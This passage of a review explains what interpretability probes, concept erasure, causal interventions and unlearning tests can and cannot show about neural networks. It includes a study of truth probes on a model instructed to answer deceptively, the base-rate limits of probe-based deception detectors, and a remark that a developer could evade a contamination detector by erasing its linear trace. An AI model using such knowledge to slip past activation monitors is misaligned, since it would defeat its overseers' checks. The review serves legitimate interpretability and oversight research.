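But a nonlinear function may still recover the property after linear erasure. In the exclusive-or example, the pairs $(a, b)$ with $Y = 0$ and those with $Y = 1$ both average to $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, so linear erasure would leave each pair unchanged, and a following layer with two hidden units could still compute $Y$ from it. If erasing a property from a middle layer doesn't hurt the model's performance, the later layers may have used what the erasure left behind. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased a property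 from one layer and probes on later layers sometimes recovered it.

### Tests on recent models

In 2026, several groups looked for the gap between extraction and use in newer networks. The cleanest case uses a task whose correct solution is known. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to continue sequences of nested brackets. After "([", the next closing bracket must be "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack. The sequence also has a depth, which is the number of open brackets (here two), and any two brackets have a distance in the tree of nested pairs.

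Depth, distance and the top of the stack were all decodable. On harder versions of the task, a linear probe's depth predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the probe's directions did not lower the network's accuracy. Removing a few directions for distance also had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it substantially. In the second layer, the attention head puts at least 98% of its attention on the bracket at the top of the stack. Blocking this link, by contrast, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

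The network may also use depth and distance to find the right bracket, one step before it retrieves the answer. Sharma and colleagues report that when they changed the vectors from which the head computes its attention, the directions for depth and distance helped determine where the head attends. Their other experiments don't establish that the network uses only the top of the stack, because the interventions were unequal. They removed the directions for depth and distance from the representation, but for the top of the stack they cut the connection that retrieves the answer, which is more drastic.

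Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked inside a single probe direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The probe predicts whether a statement is true, and the model had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

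$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one.

Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13.0% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 26.9%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features' advantage is partly built in, because the second ranking already estimates how much each feature affects the output. The comparison with random features is better evidence about probes. Removing features aligned with the probe changed about six times as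 many answers as removing random ones, so the probe is a weak guide to which features affect the answer, but better than choosing at random. Removing features that the researchers chose by both alignment and how active they are changed more answers, 17.6%.

In both studies, the network used something that a probe could find. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a case where a probe found something but there was no sign that the model used it. Behavioural economists have found that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett took 756 pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the outcome was settled, and averaged the difference between their representations in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction also separated paper outcomes from settled ones in new scenarios.

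They then added the direction to the representation while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and pushing equally hard towards "paper" raised it by 12. The median change was zero at every strength they tried. If the direction controlled the wagers, one push should have raised them and the other lowered them.

Steering's failure to move wagers is weak evidence that the model, when it bets, ignores whether an outcome is settled or on paper. As a check on the method, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it answered that question directly, and this also had little effect. Even stronger steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%.

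Gradients allow a cheaper comparison, though they don't replace an intervention. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive a model's loss is to small changes along the directions a probe has found. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation and $U$ a matrix whose columns span those $k$ directions out of $d$. The share of the squared gradient that falls within them is

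$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Random directions would have an average share of $k/d$, so they take $\log_2$ of the ratio between the two and subtract the same quantity for a control task with random labels. They followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. In the larger model's third layer, the sensitivity for parts of speech peaked early and then fell, while the probe's selectivity stayed high, so sensitivity and selectivity clearly measure different things. However, a model that is confident and correct has a small gradient in every direction, including those it needs, so a small gradient doesn't mean that the model has stopped using a property.

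### What ease of extraction does predict

Ease of extraction has a better record of predicting what a network will use after further training. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why pretrained language models often rely on shallow cues after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), even though probes find detailed grammatical information in them.

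Suppose the task is to recognize grammatical sentences, and most of the grammatical sentences in the training data are also short. A model could learn either grammar or length. Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict which feature a fine-tuned model relies on from how easily each can be extracted after pretraining, relative to the other, and how closely each goes along with the label in the fine-tuning data. They measured ease of extraction by code length. The harder the better feature is to extract compared with the shallow one, the more examples the model needs in which the two disagree.

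This makes sense because fine-tuning and probing pose the same learning problem. Both start from the pretrained representation and use gradient descent on a limited number of labelled examples. The online code measures how quickly a learner under these conditions gets good at predicting a feature. The later layers of a frozen network differ because their training ended before the probe's began.

Suppose the representation in the exclusive-or example holds $a$, $b$ and a third bit $c$ that equals $Y$ nine times out of ten. A new linear classifier trained to predict $Y$ will rely on $c$ alone and be right 90% of the time. Swapping 0 and 1 in both $a$ and $b$ leaves $Y$ unchanged, so no linear weighting of those two bits can help. But the frozen network's next layer may already compute $Y$ perfectly from $a$ and $b$ and ignore $c$. Ease of extraction would then correctly predict that the new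 classifier uses $c$, but wrongly predict that the network does too.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) shows that probing accuracy would be too coarse to predict which feature a model will use. It compared 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on between a million and about 30 billion words, in 3,471 fine-tuning runs. Most versions could learn either a grammatical feature or a superficial one almost perfectly when only that feature predicted the label. When both predicted it, the choice depended on how much text the model was pretrained on. The versions with the least pretraining never came to prefer the grammatical feature based on word forms, even after training on examples that ruled out the superficial one.

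Lovering and colleagues' result seems to carry over to models that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested whether the same two factors matter in that setting and found the same bias. In both studies, the network's weights change after the measurement.

Within a single trained network, a feature can be prominent without being important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to output several features of their input, so they knew how much each one mattered. Features that are simple to compute took up more of the representation than complex ones, although both contributed about equally to the network's behaviour. Features that the network learned earlier, or that were more common in the data,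 also took up more of it. In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), the gap between an easy and a hard feature narrowed when the network learned the hard one first, but learning order did not explain the whole gap.

Unlike linear V-information, code length can depend on the scale of the activations, so it could rank two equally important features differently just because the network learned one first.

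### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions measure a model's behaviour rather than what a probe can extract, but they don't by themselves resolve the dispute over which probes to allow. To change a property in a representation, a researcher must first specify where it is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that without limits on how the researcher may do this, the test becomes as uninformative as an unrestricted probe.

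They examine causal abstraction, a framework for showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. In the task with Mary and John, the algorithm might first work out which of the two names comes second time round, store that in a variable and then output the other name. To test this, the researcher runs the network on two sentences and uses an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to translate the representations into new coordinates. She assigns some of these coordinates to the variable, copies their values from the second sentence into the first, and translates the result back:

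$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{second}})_{\text{variable}},\; \phi(h_{\text{first}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The network then continues from $h'$. The test succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy, much as they would train a probe, and usually restrict $\phi$ to linear maps.

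Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem has five conditions. There are at most countably many inputs, and every layer gives each of them a different representation. In every layer, each possible output has some representation that produces it. The network solves the task, and it has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. The theorem covers only swaps between values that real inputs can produce.

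The second condition is the injectivity that Pimentel and colleagues assumed in 2020, and it has a similar effect here. Since a representation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can treat each input separately. For every swap, it can make the translation back land on a representation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such a representation exists, so the network's own computation between input and output hardly matters.

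The experiments show that such maps can be learned, at least partly. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network has used up this information by then. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

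The experiments on the task with the two names used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

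As with probes on untrained networks, a high score doesn't show whether the network or the map is responsible for it. The proposed remedies are also the same, such as control tasks or a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled which remedy is right for probes.

They also give the best answer to their own argument. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model represents the order of the names should work with any names. Testing on new names exposes memorization here, much as words missing from the training data do in a control task. But it can't rule out a map that learns a general solution of its own.

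Another possible answer is that linear maps are enough in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable of this kind nonlinearly, though some small networks trained on artificial tasks do. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence for nonlinear encoding. Part of the disagreement is over whether features that need two or more dimensions count as linear. Even if every known case were linear, that could be because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would miss nonlinear ones.

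### Choosing where to intervene

Interventions take more work than probes, so a researcher with a long list of properties has to decide which to test first. In a lossless layer, the information content of any property that the text determines equals the property's entropy, so it can't help her choose. Ranking by entropy would put the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags above the singular/plural distinction in any network, trained or not. A low value is useful only where a layer has lost information, since no later component can use what the layer no longer contains.

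Ease of extraction gives her a more useful order, but the evidence for it on frozen networks is thin. Features aligned with the truth probe in Gemma changed more answers than random features did, and parts of speech, which are easy to extract from BERT, mattered for its predictions. But phrase boundaries are also easy to extract, and erasing them from the last layer didn't hurt its predictions. She should be more careful about dropping a property just because a linear probe can't find it. If an attention head or a multilayer component reads the representation next, it may compute the property from it. A probe with that component's architecture is a better basis for the decision in that case.

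## What each measurement allows a researcher to claim

Researchers usually report a probe's score to support a claim about a network, and different claims need different measures. The table lists five common ones.

| Claim | Relevant quantity | What else the researcher needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The property is present" | Information content, with any probe's score on held-out data as a lower bound | Baselines that use only the input |
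| "The property is absent" or "erased" | V-information for one family of readers, information content for all readers | Stronger readers, or a proof |
| "The network computes the property at this layer" | A rise in ease of extraction | A baseline for how scores change with depth, and an intervention to show use |
| "The model knows more than it says" | Ease of extraction, compared with the model's own answers | The same questions and the same baseline for both |
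| "This probe can serve as a detector" | Accuracy in deployment | Data from the conditions in which the detector will run |

### "The property is present"

A probe of any size can support this claim if it beats the right baselines on held-out data, but those baselines can be hard to choose. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows this for benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. Liu and colleagues had trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a text was in the model's training data. On the WikiMIA dataset, the probe ranked a random training text above a random other text 69.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

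But WikiMIA's training texts are older than the others, so the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun trained a classifier on features that require no computation by the tested model's layers, such as letter sequences, punctuation and the probabilities an unrelated model assigns to the text. The classifier told the two groups apart with about 86% accuracy. Liu and colleagues' probe ranked pairs correctly only 54.0% and 51.9% of the time on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. In those tests, both groups came from the same benchmark.

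The WikiMIA result shows that the activations contain information about which texts were in the training data, but the texts themselves contain that information too. The researcher wants to know whether the network has made this label easier to extract from the activations than from the text. People would call that a claim about presence, but supporting it requires measuring ease of extraction.

A baseline can mislead even when it has the right features. In Braun's simulations, a test that compared the best layer's probe with a text classifier gave false alarms 3% of the time when the classifier had 96 features and 98.8% of the time when it had 1,200. The classifier with more features learned less well from the same number of examples, so the probe beat it more easily.

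The cleanest test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its developers had inserted a random part of a benchmark's test file into its training data, so the rest of the file served as a fair comparison. The text classifier scored 51% to 52%, close to chance. Braun read the activations before the answer appeared in the input, because activations computed over the answer could reveal how well the model does on the question. Contamination changes that performance.

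Braun reports no detection of contamination in a model that had certainly trained on the questions. One of his four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in the baseline he had estimated and subtracted. That test was for questions the model had seen 7 times, and the tests for questions seen 50 times did not detect contamination either. The activations may still contain the information, since the result shows only that his linear probe did not find it.

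### "The property is absent" or "erased"

A failed linear probe only rules out linear readers. For those, an exact guarantee is possible. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the property. Convexity shows that equal averages are enough. To see why they are also necessary, start with a linear probe whose weights are all zero and whose constants give each tag its true frequency $p(t)$. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights for tag $t$ is

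$$p(t)\,(\mu - \mu_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average vector and $\mu_t$ is the average for that tag. If any tag's average differs from the overall one, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

The method, called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It first rescales the representation to vary equally in all directions, then removes the directions that correlate with the property and undoes the rescaling.

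The guarantee is for losses such as cross-entropy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples correctly when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose a representation is a single number. It is always 0 for group A, and for group B it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe extracts 0 bits. But a rule that assigns numbers above one half to group B and the rest to group A is right 95% of the time if the groups are equally large. A researcher who reports that a property is linearly absent should therefore name the score she used.

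The averages also have to be equal within the relevant group. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. A classifier for the person's profession was still 77.3% accurate, compared with 79.3% before. The typical gap between how often it recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

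A likely reason is that LEACE equalizes the averages for women and men over all biographies, but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses this limit. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average zero. But among nurses alone, the number is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. This is another exclusive-or, with profession as one of the two bits.

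Linear erasure removes almost none of the information in a vector. For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, so two texts would end up with the same vector only if their original vectors differed only along that direction. The erased vector therefore nearly always still identifies the text, and with it any property the text determines. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write that nonlinear probes can readily recover an attribute after linear erasure. They add that it was unclear whether earlier nonlinear erasers removed the attribute or just made it harder to recover.

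Ruling out every reader requires the representation to be statistically independent of the property, so that their mutual information is zero. This is a claim for which information content is exactly the right quantity. Simai and colleagues train one network to compress a representation $X$ into a new one, $Z$, and a second network to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ together with the attribute $C$. A penalty discourages any dependence between $Z$ and $C$. Since the second network receives the attribute separately, $Z$ doesn't need to contain it, but it does need to contain everything else. If the reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is fully independent of $C$, then

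$$I(C;Z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C)$$

No reader can then extract the attribute, and $Z$ keeps as much of the remaining information as possible.

The theorem assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute. That isn't true of gender in biographies, because some professions employ more women than others. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small violations do little damage, but they also say that training on a finite sample may not meet the theorem's conditions. In practice they have to test the result with probes, and a failed probe gives only a lower bound of zero on the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no feasible method can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering the attribute without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation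 might contain the attribute in encrypted form.

Probes can't prove that a property is absent, so a researcher can make the more modest claim that erasure has made it harder to recover. Code length measures that difficulty directly, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports code length alongside probe accuracy.

Unlearning methods try to make a trained network forget part of its training data, and whether they appear to succeed can depend on the test. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined image classifiers after unlearning one category. The classifiers almost never identified that category correctly, but for five of the methods, a linear probe on their representations still recognized it 46% to 83% of the time. The lowest figure is close to the probe's result on a network retrained from scratch without that category, which is the usual standard for successful unlearning. A probe can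 learn a new category from general visual features, so its accuracy after unlearning should be compared with its accuracy on the retrained network.

More powerful probes sometimes recover more, but not always. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), switching from a linear to a two-layer probe raised recovery from 90.2% to 93.5% after one unlearning method but lowered it from 88.1% to 87.1% after another. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that a small nonlinear mapping was usually no better than a linear one at recovering what networks had lost while learning new tasks. Researchers can also test a network by training it further. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased knowledge can return when the network trains on unrelated data.

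### "The network computes the property at this layer"

If a probe scores higher after a layer than before it, the property has usually become easier to extract. The information content at a single word's position can also rise, because attention may have copied information about the property from another word. In that case, the layer has copied the property and may not have computed anything.

Interpreting a rise in probe accuracy across layers also requires a baseline for how accuracy normally changes with depth. Braun provides one by splitting texts that were not in the training data into two groups according to a surface feature and training a probe at every layer to tell the groups apart. On the WikiMIA texts, accuracy rose steeply to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell. The gap between the best and worst layers was 12.6 points in one Pythia model and 29.1 in a smaller one.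 When the two groups were more alike, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Because the split relied on differences already visible in the text, a peak in the middle layers is weak evidence that the network computes a property there for a purpose.

Even a rise well above this baseline doesn't show that the network uses the property, because later layers may ignore the direction the probe found. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The damage to BERT's word predictions was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas linear probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers. With INLP, an older method that removed 360 dimensions instead of LEACE's 17, the damage was greatest at layer 6. The three measurements would therefore give a researcher different answers about which layer matters for parts of speech.

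For current language models, the evidence that a model uses information is stronger than the evidence for where it computes that information. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from the input to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. The 7-billion-parameter Llama then needed 1.73 bits to predict each byte of text, up from 0.69. Removing the same number of random directions left the figure at 0.69. A predictor based only on token frequencies would need 2.90. The model therefore relies on linearly readable information correlated with parts of speech, but erasing it at every layer can't show which layer computes it. The size of the effect also depends on the erasure method, since an earlier one raised the figure to 3.24 bits.

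### "The model knows more than it says"

The claim is that a limited reader can answer more questions correctly from the activations than the model does. Information content is the wrong quantity for this claim, because an unlimited reader could supply the facts itself, such as the coordinates of Nairobi.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge of a factual question by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. If a probe on the model's activations ranks the answers better than the model's output probabilities do, they call the difference hidden knowledge. They found such a difference in the models they tested.

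Comparing how a probe and the model rank the same candidate answers is fairer than comparing the probe's accuracy with that of the model's written answers. But the probe still has an advantage, because it learns from labelled examples what a correct answer looks like. Testing it on new questions keeps it from succeeding by memorizing answers, but doesn't show how much the model's own answers would improve with similar training.

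In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The trained models followed the rule about 90% of the time, but when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and they would avoid, they named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average. The models seem to have knowledge that they can't report.

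Agarwal then trained probes on the vector at the end of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients the recipe would leave out. For comparison, Agarwal also asked the model directly which ingredients it would use.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Most common answer over all ingredients | 65.0% |
| Most common answer for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best linear probe (layer 24) | 81.6% |
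| Best multilayer probe (layer 24) | 83.8% |
| The model's own report | 87.8% |

The model's own report predicted its recipes better than any probe did. The model's failure to list the ingredients isn't evidence that it couldn't access that knowledge, because it reported the knowledge when asked a different question. Researchers should try several ways of asking before they claim that a model has hidden knowledge.

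The best probe's gain also depends on the baseline. It is almost 19 points over the most common answer overall, but only 6.4 over the most common answer for each ingredient. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from soy sauce and sugar, the ingredients whose use varies most between dishes. Agarwal warns that the probe may simply recognize the dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe wouldn't contain soy sauce.

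Another problem is that the recipes used to test the probes seem to come from a model that had not learned the rule. In the published results, garlic was missing from only 19% of these recipes, although the trained models left out all five ingredients more than 90% of the time when given an ordinary request. If the model had not learned the rule, the result is about its ability to predict its own recipes, not about a rule it follows but can't state.

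### "This probe can serve as a detector"

A probe used as a detector only has to classify new cases correctly. Someone who wants to flag deceptive answers or contaminated benchmarks has no reason to prefer a weak probe or require high selectivity. A large probe can combine features that the network keeps separate without making the detector worse. The network also doesn't have to use the property that the probe detects.

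A detector needs to be accurate under the conditions in which it will run, and a held-out part of the training dataset may not represent those conditions. Liu and colleagues' contamination probe was well above chance on WikiMIA but close to chance on benchmarks without WikiMIA's difference in dates, so a researcher relying on the WikiMIA score would have expected a usable detector.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how rare the property is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, 99% of its alarms are correct, but if only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, about 9% of its alarms are correct.

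A good test score also doesn't predict how well a detector will work when someone tries to evade it. Braun notes that a developer could hide contamination by removing its linear trace from the activations while keeping most of the benefit to the benchmark score. If the network doesn't depend on the information a detector reads, removing that information does little harm to its performance. A detector may therefore be harder to evade if the model uses the property, even though detection doesn't require this.

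### What philosophers and neuroscientists require

Probing studies call any vector inside a network a representation. Philosophers usually want more before they say that a system represents something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature, meaning that their mutual information is above zero.
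- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up when circumstances change slightly.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

His example is a map of Toronto. A traveller who navigates by the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information.

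Yetman's condition on information excludes very little in a language model, since a lossless layer meets it for everything the text determines. The other three conditions therefore have to do most of the excluding, and a probe can't establish any of the three. Exploitability is the closest of these to ease of extraction, but it concerns what the system itself can use. A probe modelled on an attention head measures what such a head could extract with suitable weights, whereas Yetman asks whether the system can adjust its behaviour to the information. He expects that answering this will usually require changing the state and observing the behaviour.

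Harding proposed a similar account in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). As Yetman summarizes it, to represent a property, a pattern of activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information for a particular task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding's test for these criteria uses probes alongside other techniques.

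Yetman disagrees with Harding on two points. He thinks tying a representation to one task makes it less useful as an explanation, because a map should explain journeys between any two points in the city. He also doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent. Harding wants errors in the representation to explain failures, but Yetman replies that a driver who keeps to the highways does just as well with a map that is wrong everywhere else.

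Scoring a probe against correct labels can penalize it for detecting a network's misrepresentation. Suppose a network mistakes the noun "love" for a verb, and the mistake affects both its vector for the word and the words it produces next. A probe that outputs "verb" has read the vector correctly but is marked wrong because the treebank label is "noun". A more accurate probe might recover the correct label from the surrounding words and so hide the network's mistake. The most accurate probe is therefore not always the best one for finding out what the network represents, in Harding's sense.

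Neuroscientists make the same distinction between information that is available and information that is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the total decodable information in a neural system from the information that later stages decode. In its main example, human vision, researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object.

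Most probing studies test whether a probe predicts the true label, but not whether its errors coincide with the network's. If the errors coincide, the probe may be detecting information the network uses, though both could also fail on the same difficult inputs. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information to determine whether the network uses it.

They also warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When researchers temporarily silence a particular brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, their singing recovers. The temporary silencing had disturbed other circuits that depend on the region, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own function.
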